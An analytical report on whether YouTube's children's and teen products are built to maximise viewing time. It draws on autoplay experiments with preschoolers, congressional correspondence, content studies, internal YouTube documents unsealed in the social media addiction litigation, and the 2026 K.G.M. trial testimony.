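Three-year-olds rarely plan when to stop watching, whereas adults still watching at two in the morning have often ignored a bedtime they set themselves. A young child usually stops because the programme ends or a parent tells her to, so a product for small children can lengthen viewing just by removing the ending.

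YouTube's products for children are built around time spent if the company chooses their features and ranks their videos mainly to keep children watching longer. Its settings for children have moved away from this since 2021, when it turned off autoplay by default in YouTube Kids. But it has not said what it trains the app's ranking software to predict or increase.

### Why small children find it hard to stop

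To stop watching, a child has to resist something pleasant, remember what comes next and switch to it. Psychologists call these abilities executive function, and they are still weak in early childhood. In *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026) tested two-year-olds' executive function by having them wait for a snack, hold back a first response and sort things by a new rule.

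According to *Coco's Videos* (Hiniker, Heung and colleagues, 2018), children begin to plan and make purposeful choices at about three, and they improve with practice. Until then, they depend heavily on external cues. In the two-selves model, a reflective self is responsible for stopping. For a preschooler, a parent has to do much of that work, but may be cooking in another room. When a video ends, the child briefly has nothing to watch, and the sudden quiet may bring the parent in.

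### An experiment with 24 families

Hiniker's team built a tablet app that played videos from YouTube. Twenty-four families with a child aged three to five used it at home for three weeks. Each child set a time limit, chose an activity for afterwards, such as reading or playing outside, and picked videos to fill the time. A cartoon character called Coco gave a warning before the last video and another a minute before the end. When the playlist finished, Coco announced the chosen activity and asked whether the child was ready.

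Only this final screen changed from week to week, and the order varied between families:

- In the neutral version, a button let the child start a new playlist.
- In the autoplay version, the screen had the same button and a small player in one corner, which kept playing videos that YouTube recommended.
- In the lock-out version, the screen had no button and did not respond for three minutes.

With autoplay, children kept using the tablet longest after the playlist ended. The researchers reported the differences in logarithms without giving the base. The difference between the autoplay and neutral versions was 0.189, which means about 21% more time with autoplay if the logarithms were natural and about 55% more if they were base 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.377, so the true effect could be close to zero. The difference between autoplay and the lock-out was larger and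 more certain. The lock-out did not clearly shorten use compared with the neutral version, so forcing children to stop seems to have added little to reminding them.

The tablet also recorded sound around the end of each playlist. Children answered Coco aloud 40% of the time without autoplay and 16% of the time with it. With autoplay, they were less likely to move on by themselves, and parents had to step in more often. Some children took their plans seriously. When one mother joked that her daughter might like to clean the living room next, the girl replied, "No, I picked play outside." A boy thought he could not go to bed because he had picked the wrong activity and Coco had not told him it was bedtime.

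In a later survey of the parents, 71% preferred the app without the extra videos, 29% had no preference and nobody preferred having them. But extra viewing was sometimes welcome. When dinner was still half an hour away, one mother agreed that her child should make another playlist.

These families were mostly white and well-off. Hiniker and colleagues also analysed 292 recordings from 24 children as if each were independent, which makes the differences in the recordings look more certain than they are. The effect on YouTube Kids could be larger, because a full-screen video would probably hold a child's attention better than one in a corner with Coco talking over it. It could also be smaller, because the neutral version had an unusually good ending, with two warnings and a planned next activity, so turning autoplay off elsewhere may achieve less.

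### The letter from Congress

In April 2021, three years after that study, autoplay was still always on in YouTube Kids. Raja Krishnamoorthi, chair of the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2021), wrote to Susan Wojcicki that this "places the onus on the child to stop their viewing activity". He also objected that the app based recommendations on a child's viewing and search history, and accused YouTube of exploiting children with low-quality, commercial videos.

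YouTube Kids had a timer, but it gave parents only limited control over viewing time. Heilweil, in *YouTube's kids app has a rabbit hole problem* (2021), reported that parents could set it for up to an hour and had to set it again for every session. By then, the app had more than 35 million weekly viewers.

The letter's evidence was uneven. Its figures on content came from University of Michigan research, described in Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids’ YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads*. About 4% of the videos that children aged eight and under watched had high educational value, and almost half featured or promoted products. Ortutay (2021), in *Lawmakers call YouTube Kids a 'wasteland of vapid' content*, mistakenly credited the 4% to House researchers. The research covered children's YouTube viewing in general, so it revealed little about the Kids app. The letter also said that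 too much screen time could damage parts of the brain that children use for language. The study it cited found associations, which could reflect other differences between children who watch a lot and those who watch less.

The complaint about autoplay was much stronger because anyone could check it by opening the app. YouTube told Heilweil that users would be able to control the feature "in the coming months", but did not explain why it had taken so long. Krishnamoorthi said that forced autoplay had increased children's time on the app. This is likely, given what happened in the 24 homes, but he gave no figures.

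### What YouTube changed

In August 2021, YouTube announced that it would add an autoplay switch to the Kids app and leave it off by default. It would also turn autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17 on the main service and turn on reminders to take a break and go to bed. In January 2026, it announced that parents would be able to limit scrolling through Shorts. The table shows how each measure works and what is known about its effect.

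| Measure | Default | Who can change it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay in YouTube Kids | Off | Parent or child, unless a parent disables it | Preschoolers stopped sooner without autoplay in Hiniker's study |
| Autoplay for ages 13 to 17 | Off | The teenager, unless a parent has turned it off on a supervised account | Adults in the Netflix experiment watched less without it |
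| Timer in YouTube Kids, as of 2021 | Off | Parent | No figures on use or effect |
| Break and bedtime reminders for under-18s | On | The teenager, or a parent through a supervised account | YouTube staff did not know whether they worked |
| Daily limit on Shorts | No limit | Parent | No figures on use or effect |
| Quality principles in recommendations | Applied by YouTube | YouTube | No comparison of viewing before and after |

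The change to autoplay is the best evidence against the charge. Autoplay lengthened viewing in both experiments, so YouTube had good reason to expect that children would watch less once it turned the feature off by default. It acted after pressure from Congress and campaigners, but they had not forced it to choose this default. A company that prioritised children's viewing time could have left autoplay on and added a switch to turn it off. Josh Golin, who had campaigned against the app's adverts in 2015, had warned Heilweil that parents might never use such a switch.

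The default is easy to undo, however. A child using the Kids app can turn autoplay on, and it then stays on until somebody turns it off. To stop a child from doing this, a parent has to select "Disable autoplay" in a separate settings area called Family Center. Teenagers can also turn autoplay on, and on Wi-Fi it then stops automatically after four hours, according to YouTube's help page.

The reminders give viewers a cue to stop, but a teenager who wants to keep watching can change the setting. YouTube says the reminders have helped people understand and manage their screen time. In an internal draft on teenagers' wellbeing, however, its staff wrote that they did not know whether the reminders "work" and had not looked into it very deeply.

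### A limit of zero minutes

The Shorts limit of 2026 is a stronger measure because a parent can set it before the child starts watching. YouTube suggests setting it to zero, which turns off the feed entirely, when a teenager needs to do homework, and to 60 minutes for a long car journey. YouTube's *Helping families across Europe build healthy digital habits* announced the limit for parents in Europe, and Google's *Empowering Canadian Families* announced it for those in Canada.

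Allcott and colleagues found that adults who set their own limits used six apps 16% less. Those adults wanted to cut down, but a 14-year-old whose mother sets a limit on YouTube Shorts may not want to. The Shorts limit applies only to scrolling through Shorts, so a child who reaches it can move on to longer videos. Parents can use it only if they know it exists and supervise the child's account.

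YouTube also adjusts what it recommends to under-18s for reasons other than engagement. It has quality principles for children's videos and introduced a similar set for teenagers in 2026, which it uses to recommend educational channels such as Khan Academy more often. For teenagers, it also spaces out videos that are harmless to watch once but could be harmful if watched repeatedly, such as those comparing people's bodies. These rules suggest that YouTube doesn't rank young people's videos by watch time alone, but they don't limit how long a child can watch.

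### Most children watch somewhere else

The settings in YouTube Kids protect only the children who use the app, and those children seem to be a small minority even among toddlers. Woods and colleagues asked 361 parents of two-year-olds in a Midwestern American state what their children watched.

| What the child usually watched | Children | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main YouTube service, regularly | 175 | 48.5% |
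| YouTube Kids, regularly | 20 | 5.5% |
| Both, regularly | 25 | 6.9% |
| Either, occasionally | 38 | 10.5% |
| Neither | 103 | 28.5% |

Of the 220 regular viewers, 175 used only the main service. The sample came from one area and does not represent the whole country, but the pattern resembles the one Ofcom found among older British children.

Some of these toddlers watched on a parent's account. YouTube sets the autoplay default by the account holder's age, so a two-year-old watching nursery rhymes on her father's account gets the adult default, which is on. The help page mentions no exception for children's videos. YouTube could turn off autoplay for videos labelled "made for kids", since that label already determines how it handles viewers' data. Campaigners asked for roughly this in a petition hosted by Action Network, which called for autoplay to be off by default for all children's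 videos on both services.

Parents can set a four-digit code on a television, according to Google's *Parental controls for YouTube Kids profiles*. A child then needs the code to watch without signing in or to open an older person's account. But parents have to turn this on themselves, and it does not apply to phones.

### What the main service recommends to children

Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, studied what older children might see on the main service. In January 2022, a researcher searched for 12 terms popular with children aged 6 to 11, such as "Minecraft", "MrBeast" and "try not to laugh". For each term, the researcher opened the first result that was not an advert, then repeatedly chose at random from 12 recommendations until there were 20 screens of recommendations. Trained students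 coded the resulting 2,880 thumbnails for six features.

| Feature of the thumbnail | Present at all | Clearly present | Trend over 20 screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue | 91.5% | 35.8% | None |
| Loud colours, lettering or faces | 79.1% | 32.2% | Slight rise |
| Luxury and wish fulfilment | 44.7% | 14.8% | None |
| Creepy or disturbing images | 44.6% | 15.3% | None |
| Violence, danger and pranks | 40.6% | 9.7% | None |
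| Gender stereotypes and sexualised images | 18.2% | 4.8% | Slight fall |

The figures for features "present at all" make many of the pictures sound worse than they would look. For example, lava counted as a dangerous substance, and it is common in Minecraft. But the clear cases still include a good deal that many parents would not choose for a seven-year-old.

The team had expected problematic thumbnails to become more common as the researcher followed the recommendations, but most kinds did not. Perhaps they were so common at the start that there was little room for an increase. The researcher also chose videos at random, whereas a child drawn to horror might keep clicking on it and be shown more. The researcher used a new computer without signing in, so YouTube had no earlier history to use.

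These results are good evidence that creators use curiosity and shock to compete for children's attention. They do not show that YouTube's software is more likely to select such thumbnails, because the researchers did not compare them with thumbnails it had not selected. They also do not show how long any child would have watched.

Woods and colleagues collected the recent viewing of 158 toddlers on the main YouTube service between 2022 and 2024 and coded 1,032 videos. About 39% relied heavily on effects such as giggles and animations that seemed intended to hold attention. Almost half offered what the researchers call vicarious pleasure, such as watching other people eat sweets or play with toys. About 17% had strong educational content. The share was 4% in the earlier Michigan research, but the ages and coding rules differed, so the higher figure doesn't show that YouTube's quality principles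 worked.

A quarter of the videos lasted more than 45 minutes, so long compilations were still a normal part of toddlers' viewing several years after creators began making them. But parents may also choose long videos because they want some quiet time.

The researchers had expected children with weaker executive function to watch more attention-grabbing videos, either because the videos appealed to them or because YouTube's feed then recommended more of them, but they found no association. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that the feed recommends worse videos to the most susceptible toddlers, because parents choose much of what two-year-olds watch and the researchers compared the content of the videos, not how hard each child found it to stop watching.

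### Videos made with AI

Software can now generate a nursery-rhyme cartoon from a few lines of text, so combining popular characters and keywords, the practice that caused the scandal of 2017, costs much less than it did. The two content studies cannot show how common these AI-generated videos have become. Radesky and colleagues collected their thumbnails before such tools were widely available. Half of the videos in Woods's sample dated from before about October 2021 and three-quarters from before about April 2023, and the researchers did not record whether any were made with AI.

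Toddlers' preference for old videos may slow the spread of new AI-made ones, which have to compete with songs that children already know and ask for. But someone who can make hundreds of cheap cartoons needs only a few to succeed, and watch time remains a weak safeguard for toddlers.

The Action Network petition also demanded that YouTube stop using algorithms to recommend children's videos. That would prevent the algorithms from promoting bad AI-made cartoons to children, but it would also make good new programmes harder to find. YouTube prefers to rank videos by quality, which depends on its systems detecting poor cartoons, whether or not they were made with AI. Parents who want more certainty can choose "Approved content only" in the Kids app, which limits the child to videos, channels and collections that the parent has picked.

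### A product that "keeps a kid/teen for life"

The strongest statements about Google's motives are in slides called "Business Case for Kids and Families at Google", which became Exhibit 741 in the lawsuits against social media companies. According to the slides, bringing children into Google's range of products leads to "brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime". A comment on them mentions the case for a "cool" product that "keeps a kid/teen for life".

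Tech Oversight Project, the campaign group that publicised the exhibit, gives it two dates. Its *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026) dates the slides to November 2020, while its *YouTube* (2026) dates the exhibit to January 2021. Someone may have added the comment after the slides were finished, but neither document explains the difference. NBC News quotes a similar line about schools from a November 2020 Google presentation: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life."

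The comment shows that someone at Google saw children as future customers, which is unsurprising in a business case. It concerns Google's products broadly, including those it sells to schools, and does not cover how YouTube Kids ranks videos. Lifelong loyalty is also a different goal from long viewing sessions. It gives Google a reason to get children using its products early, but also a reason to avoid upsetting parents so much that they delete the app.

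YouTube's earlier target to "grow kids' engagement and gaming watch time", part of its billion-hour goal, is more directly about time spent. The target's published wording does not mention the Kids app, and YouTube has not said whether such a target guided the app.

### What is known about each service

The visible design of the Kids app no longer fits the charge that it is built around time spent very well. Autoplay is off by default, and parents can disable it, limit the catalogue or stop new viewing from influencing recommendations. The charge fitted much better before August 2021, because the app kept playing videos and families could not turn this off.

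Supervised accounts on the main service give parents the most control over Shorts, and YouTube's *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) lists reminders that are on by default for everyone under 18. But a supervised child still uses a service whose main measure of success is valued watch time. YouTube has not explained in its published papers how far it changes that objective for children.

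A child on a parent's account gets the adult defaults, and the ranking system may not detect that a child is watching. The charge is strongest here because engineers built that system to increase viewing. Even if they now count only the viewing that people would rate well, a three-year-old can't read the surveys that supply those ratings.

Krishnamoorthi's letter asked for the information that would settle much of the question for the Kids app. YouTube had sent a first reply by May 2021 and promised more, but it has not made these facts public:

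- what the app's software predicts or tries to raise, and how much weight minutes watched have in the score
- whether the app has any measure of satisfaction, and whether it comes from children or their parents
- how long children's sessions last, including those of the heaviest users
- what share of viewing came from autoplay, recommendations and search
- what YouTube's own tests showed about autoplay before and after it changed the default

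The last of these may be the most useful. If YouTube found that children watched much less without autoplay and kept it off anyway, that would be strong evidence that it does not put time spent first. But if it had known this for years before 2021, the same figures would show how long it had left autoplay on despite knowing that it increased children's viewing.

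## From 2025 to 2026: what YouTube's internal documents show

Lawyers obtained some of YouTube's unpublished tests of autoplay and estimates of how many people watched for longer than they wanted. They got them through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents. Most of the YouTube documents came out in MDL 3047, a large group of cases against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube before one federal court in California. The plaintiffs number more than 10,000 individuals, 800 school districts and 40 state attorneys general, according to a news story on Newswav.

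### How the documents became public

Both sides had asked the courts to keep many of the documents secret. On 28 October 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was hearing parallel cases in a California state court, let the plaintiffs' lawyers display some of them. The companies' lawyers objected repeatedly, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). Two days later, a federal judge ordered a 5,807-page filing unsealed, according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs*.

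Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, warned in January 2026 that she would generally not seal business information more than three years old, and repeated the warning in her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The plaintiffs were still filing partly unsealed YouTube exhibits on 30 March, according to the case page of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

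The public can see only some of YouTube's internal documents. The fullest guide to them is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which lawyers for six school districts argued that a jury should hear their cases. Because it argues for one side, it quotes the most damaging lines. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed in February to let one district's case go to trial, but at that stage she had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so her ruling doesn't establish what the documents mean.

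Tech Oversight, the campaign group that publicised Google's business case for children, made its own selection from the exhibits and used a press release about them to urge Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university research centre, gives a more independent reading. Chapman and Steinberg caution that the documents cover many years, mix American and worldwide data, and leave out some of YouTube's newer safety features.

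### "Viewer addiction" and an "addictive" app

On 7 June 2012, three months after YouTube began ranking videos by watch time, an employee emailed colleagues notes from a review of an app for creators. The notes included the line "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction." When lawyers asked John Harding, a YouTube vice president of engineering, about the line in 2025, he said it "doesn't even make sense" because the app was for people making videos. Newswav reported that he wasn't sure YouTube had ever released the app.

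Harding's answer isn't quite enough to dismiss the line, since the designers of an app for creators might still have wanted to help creators win audiences that kept coming back. But the published accounts don't name the writer or show that anyone adopted the goal. The plaintiffs' brief cites the email in a passage about the recommendation algorithm and doesn't mention the creator app. Tech Oversight Project names the app review as the source but still presents the line as an admission about YouTube as a whole. The email is very weak evidence of what YouTube intended for its feeds.

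A presentation from 2016 is more serious because it stated an aim for the product that viewers used. The team behind YouTube's main app told executives that it wanted to create an app that was "Addictive", and explained, "Our app experience should compel users to come back more and more often." People in the industry often used "addictive" as praise, and the explanation describes frequent visits, not visits that people can't end. But "compel" is an odd word for a service that people are glad to return to. Tech Oversight's list of key findings includes the 2012 email but omits this presentation.

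The same presentation called autoplay "the single most impactful launch in YouTube history". Chapman and Steinberg report that autoplay immediately raised watch time by 8% on desktop and by 4% overall. Soon after the launch, YouTube credited it with 16% of desktop watch time, according to the plaintiffs' brief. If the two desktop figures cover the same period, every 100 minutes of desktop viewing became 108, and autoplay supplied about 17 of the 108. Roughly half of those 17 minutes were therefore extra, and the rest replaced videos that people would have picked themselves.

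YouTube's staff had expected watch time to increase. A later internal presentation described more watch time as "an explicit goal of the project". This settles why YouTube turned autoplay on by default, which public accounts from 2014 and 2015 had left open. It does not show that staff expected viewers to regret the extra minutes.

### Autoplay at night

In February 2018, YouTube staff prepared slides on autoplay and "tech addiction". Tech Oversight Project quotes their conclusion in full: "Autoplay could be potentially disrupting sleep patterns." The staff added that turning it off or limiting it at night "could result in sleep savings". The plaintiffs' brief omits this uncertainty and says that the slides labelled autoplay a disrupter of sleep patterns.

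The staff were describing a plausible risk, not a measured effect. They had some reason for concern, since another internal presentation recorded that autoplay's share of watch time doubled at night. This could have been because people had fallen asleep, were too tired to choose, or were happy to let the next video run.

The slides are good evidence that people at YouTube had identified both the risk and a simple remedy by early 2018. YouTube turned autoplay off by default for teenagers in August 2021, three and a half years later. None of the published excerpts explains the delay. The new default reached only teenagers who had signed in and given their real age, and YouTube knew that many had not. In 2020 it had launched software in Europe to estimate users' ages, but it did not announce that it would use such software for American users until February 2025.

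### "Tricks" and dopamine

In the April 2018 slides on dopamine, YouTube's user-research team reviewed outside research. The team wrote that short videos give viewers a "quick fix" of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and compared the feeling to the effect of drugs. It also described an "addiction cycle" that recommendations could contribute to.

The best-known passage describes autoplay and recommendations as "tricks to encourage binge-watching". Tech Oversight Project's January list of exhibits included the sentence before it: "Researchers feel that YT is built with the intention of being addictive." In its March report, the organisation began the quotation at "Designed with tricks" and attributed the word "tricks" to YouTube's own researchers. Without the opening sentence, the passage reads as an admission by YouTube rather than a summary of other people's opinion.

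In another internal review from 2018, YouTube staff wrote that the company's algorithms aim to "keep people hooked on the screen", citing "Lewis, 2018", probably the Guardian's report on Chaslot's program. If so, the staff were repeating a journalist's criticism, and plaintiffs then quoted them as if they had confirmed it from inside the company.

The reviews show that staff had read the criticism and thought colleagues should know about it. YouTube launched Shorts in the United States about three years later, so it had notice of a possible problem with short videos before it built a feed of them. But the reviews are only as reliable as the studies they cite, and the quoted passages contain no test of dopamine or anything else on YouTube's viewers.

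### How many people watched too much

Brian Marquardt and Reid Watson, who worked on digital wellbeing at YouTube, wrote a strategy document on screen time in 2018. They estimated that about 10% of users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched more than two hours a day. Staff included similar estimates and user survey answers in short papers for a 2019 strategy meeting. The table combines figures from the plaintiffs' brief and from Chapman and Steinberg.

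| What staff reported | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Habitually watched over two hours a day | about 10% | Ages 13 to 24 |
| Watched after midnight on school nights | about 7% | Teenagers |
| Regretted how long they had stayed in the past week | about 13% | Young users |
| Lost track of time on YouTube | 23% | Young users |
| Said YouTube interfered with work, school or homework | 20% | Young users |
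| Said YouTube had cut into their sleep | 30% | Ages 18 to 24 |

Chapman and Steinberg give the age range for regret as 13 to 24 in one passage and 18 to 24 in another, so the table uses the term "young users" instead.

If 32 million people were 10% of the group, the group had about 320 million people, so the estimate must cover far more than the United States. It also includes many adults. Tech Oversight Project nevertheless describes it as an exact count of "minors trapped in harmful usage patterns". Two hours a day is heavy use, but the figure doesn't show how many of those viewers were harmed or wanted to stop.

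Marquardt and Watson also wrote that teenage "night owls" were 88% more likely to have emotional and behavioural problems. Tech Oversight changed "have" to "develop", which makes late viewing sound like the cause, but teenagers who are already unhappy may well stay up later. The published excerpt gives no source for the figure.

The answers about regret are more useful because they come from viewers. YouTube estimated that the 13% who regretted their time amounted to about 36 million people. The question covered a week of viewing, while each star rating that feeds YouTube's ranking system covers a single video. The engineers don't mention using such answers in their published papers on ranking.

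Employees set out a broader plan in *Double Rainbow*, a presentation on digital wellbeing that they began in 2018 and revised for years. They named late-night use, habitual heavy use, unintentional use and problematic content as the main causes of harm to viewers' wellbeing. They also wrote, "YouTube is designed around increasing users' engagement, not maintaining user's intention."

These employees wanted to change the product, which gave them a reason to describe it harshly, but they knew it well, and their description fits what YouTube's engineers had published about its ranking. The description is hard to reconcile with Goodrow's 2026 testimony that YouTube is "not designed to maximize time", quoted in Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), though he could fairly reply that the ranking had changed since 2018. The comparison of YouTube to a slot machine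 is weaker evidence, because the presentation attributes it to outside experts.

### Daily use and wellbeing in 2019

Driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with efforts to improve digital wellbeing, according to one of the papers for the 2019 strategy meeting. Judging by the page numbers in the plaintiffs' brief, this remark comes two pages after proposals to get people to start long viewing sessions and to introduce feeds with "more scrolling". It therefore probably came from people planning growth, not from a wellbeing team complaining about them. That makes it better evidence, since the planners had less reason to exaggerate the conflict.

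Tech Oversight Project goes further, saying that YouTube admitted the two aims were "fundamentally incompatible" and chose usage over health. "Not well aligned" is milder, and the sentence containing it does not record a decision. The group also follows that sentence with a line about a "zero-sum trade-off", but that line is about whether comments or the "Up next" list should get more of viewers' attention on a phone.

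Tech Oversight contrasts the remark with Stanphill's statement to the Senate that year, in which she called digital wellbeing a top company goal. The paper doesn't prove her wrong, because a company can have conflicting goals. But senators asking whether YouTube's business worked against its viewers' wellbeing would have wanted to know that its own staff saw a conflict.

### "Wasn't as high a ROI"

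In September 2021, YouTube had just changed the autoplay default for teenagers and turned on their bedtime reminders. In a comment on slides about its next wellbeing projects, a product manager wrote that the team had looked into late-night use but it "wasn't as high a ROI" (return on investment) as some other work.

Tech Oversight Project put this comment under the heading "Sleep Safety Features Killed Due to Low ROI" and said that protecting children's sleep "wasn't profitable enough". The quoted comment mentions neither children nor profit. Product teams also use "ROI" for the benefit they expect from a given amount of engineering work, and the other projects may have concerned wellbeing too. The comment shows that the team had considered doing more about late-night use and had given it a lower priority, but it doesn't describe a finished feature being cancelled.

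In other comments on the slides, one person asked whether people even knew the wellbeing tools existed. Another wrote, "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" Without measuring wellbeing, a company cannot know which project would improve it most, so any estimate of return that referred to benefits for viewers must have been largely guesswork.

### The endless feed

The most recent of these documents is the draft on teenagers' wellbeing in which staff admitted they did not know whether the break reminders worked. In January, Tech Oversight Project called it undated. In March, the group dated it to August 2024 and attributed it to James Beser, Erin Turner and Jyoti Ramnath of the youth product team.

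They called "prolonged unintentional use" one of the two biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing on YouTube, because it took time away from friends and sleep. The other was poor recommendations that could make unhealthy beliefs or behaviour seem normal. They wrote that these concerns were "loudest" for short videos because of their "lack of depth and infinite feed experience".

Tech Oversight's heading is "Infinite Feed Identified as Direct Cause of Teen Sleep Displacement". The draft does link the endless feed to the problem, and it came from staff who ran products for young people, so their judgement deserves weight. But it describes where concerns were strongest. The quoted passage does not report a test in which teenagers slept more with a different feed, and it gives the content of the videos as a second reason.

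The draft also described YouTube as behind most popular social media platforms on time limits within the app. Tech Oversight shortens this to "YouTube 'Falls Behind Most Popular Social Media Platforms'", which sounds like a judgement of safety in general. In January 2026, about 17 months after the draft, YouTube announced that parents would be able to limit Shorts. The timing fits Google's claim that staff look for problems so the company can fix them, though the lawsuits had given the company a strong reason to act.

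### Google's reply

In a statement quoted by Newswav, a Google spokesperson told reporters, "These cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts mischaracterize our responsible product design work." The spokesperson said the documents prove that YouTube's teams actively look for challenges to provide high-quality, age-appropriate products.

Google is right that its opponents have been selective, and the words they left out about the creator app, the outside researchers and the possible effect on sleep all matter. "Decade-old" fits the 2012 email and the 2016 presentation, but most of the important documents date from 2018 to 2024. Many of them show employees looking for problems, and it would be perverse to punish a company merely for having researchers who ask whether its product is bad for people.

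But if YouTube's staff found these problems, then YouTube knew about them, so this defence raises the question of what it did in response. It introduced optional break reminders in 2018, bedtime reminders in 2020 and stronger defaults for teenagers in 2021. The plaintiffs point out in their brief that YouTube was designing an endless "Up next" list for phones at about the time it announced the bedtime reminders.

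### Knowledge, intention and effect

There is strong evidence that YouTube knew of a risk to viewers' wellbeing and of widespread regret. By 2019, staff working on growth as well as wellbeing had written about the conflict between more use and viewers' wellbeing, and the company had survey evidence that millions of young people regretted the time they spent on YouTube. This does not establish that the company knew how much of the regret autoplay or the feed had caused.

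The documents show that YouTube set out to make people watch for longer and return more often. They do not show a plan to make people watch against their own wishes, though the 2016 aim of an "Addictive" app comes closest. When YouTube introduced a wellbeing tool that let people bundle notifications into one daily message, its criterion for success was a "neutral" effect on watch time, according to the plaintiffs' brief. An employee explained that staff checked such figures "to make sure we didn't break anything".

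The plaintiffs infer that YouTube knew the tools were useless, since a tool that helps people watch less should reduce watch time. This goes too far, because users had to switch the tools on, and a tool that few people use can help those people without noticeably changing total watch time. But a team that treats a fall in viewing as a sign that something is broken is badly suited to designing a tool that helps people watch less.

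The evidence of an effect is strongest for features that designers added. Besides the figures for autoplay, the plaintiffs cite testimony that making the "Up next" list endless increased the time people spent on YouTube. The published excerpts don't report whether viewers were glad to have spent that time, or whether viewers with the feature regretted more of their viewing than viewers without it.

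The documents contain much less about whether the ranking system learned to exploit tired or impulsive viewers. Chapman and Steinberg quote a senior engineer who wrote that maximising watch time had meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had when coming to YouTube". This confirms that the objective left out what people had come for, but not that the software learned to favour videos they found hard to stop watching. The public version of the plaintiffs' brief blacks out the number of changes YouTube made to its recommendations in 2018 and the resulting increase in time spent on the service.

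## In 2026: the verdict against YouTube, the settlements and the new rules

In early 2026, jurors in Los Angeles saw some of YouTube's internal documents in the first trial over whether YouTube and Instagram had addicted a child. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian whom court papers call K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and had posted 284 videos there before she left elementary school, according to *Google lawyer on YouTube* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Google and Meta as defendants. The trial was a bellwether, a test case that both sides use to judge how thousands of similar lawsuits might go.

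### Why her lawyers blamed the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's case would probably have failed if she had blamed particular videos. Her lawyers instead blamed features the companies had built. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, which the lawyers said made the apps a "digital casino".

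Judge Carolyn Kuhl told jurors to ignore the content of what Kaley had watched. She also instructed them not to hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to Kaley. That instruction is quoted in AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a critical commentary from a think tank. The jury could therefore consider that another video had started automatically, but could not blame YouTube for recommending that particular video. As evidence of exploitation, the verdict is limited to features that designers added. It leaves open whether the ranking system learned to choose videos that Kaley would find hard to stop watching.

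Meta argued after the trial that design and content cannot be separated in this way. It said Kaley was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some merit, since autoplay would not keep people watching dull videos. But a feature can also have its own effect. In the Netflix experiment, both groups could choose from the same programmes, and the group with autoplay off watched for less time.

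### Goodrow's testimony

Cristos Goodrow, by then a vice president of engineering, defended the billion-hour goal in court. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. Goodrow replied that YouTube is "not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to an AFP report in The Star. He added that "we don't want anybody to be addicted to anything".

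Goodrow also said that YouTube would see relentless scrolling as a failure, because people should be able to watch what they want "as quickly as possible every time". In 2012 he took nearly the opposite position, preferring the ten-minute bow-tie video to the one-minute lesson. His point about scrolling suits the home page better than Shorts. Someone who scrolls a long way down the home page may not be finding anything good, but swiping from clip to clip is the normal way to watch Shorts.

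His description is a fairly good fit for the satisfaction objective that YouTube's engineers published in 2024, but a much worse fit for the system Kaley grew up with. She was six in about 2012, so much of her childhood on YouTube fell in the years when the company measured every change by its effect on watch time.

Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep watching YouTube, and said the company had introduced timers and break reminders for that reason. YouTube launched the first of these reminders in 2018, when Kaley was about 12.

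### Half an hour a day

YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, told the jury that "infinite scroll is not infinite." He relied heavily on Kaley's viewing records, which showed an average of 29 minutes a day on YouTube over five years, and 1 minute 14 seconds a day on Shorts.

The Shorts figure is a strong defence. If both averages cover the same period, Shorts made up about 4% of her viewing, so she can't have spent much of her time on the endless feed, whatever its effect on other people.

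The 29-minute daily average is less conclusive. It adds up to about 880 hours over five years, and it could come from half an hour every day or from nearly three and a half hours every Saturday. YouTube told the jury that Kaley watched less as she got older, so an average that leaves out her early years would understate how much she watched as a small child. She testified that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). Even so, 29 minutes is well below the 52 minutes a day that Ofcom found among British users aged 8 to 14.

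Li also said that users could turn off or change every YouTube feature Lanier had criticised. That answer works better for adults than for a six-year-old, who may not know that a setting exists. It also leaves out the effect of defaults.

### The argument over addiction

The two sides disagreed about whether social media addiction exists and whether Kaley had it. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told jurors that some researchers doubt the condition exists and others think "addiction" is the wrong word for heavy use. He acknowledged that many mental health professionals believe in it. He said three of them had treated Kaley and none had diagnosed her with it.

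Schmidt also played recorded testimony from Thomas Suberman, who had treated her. Suberman said that, as he remembered, social media was "not the through-line" of her main problems. Her records described emotional abuse, bullying and worries about her body, and Schmidt blamed her struggles largely on a troubled home.

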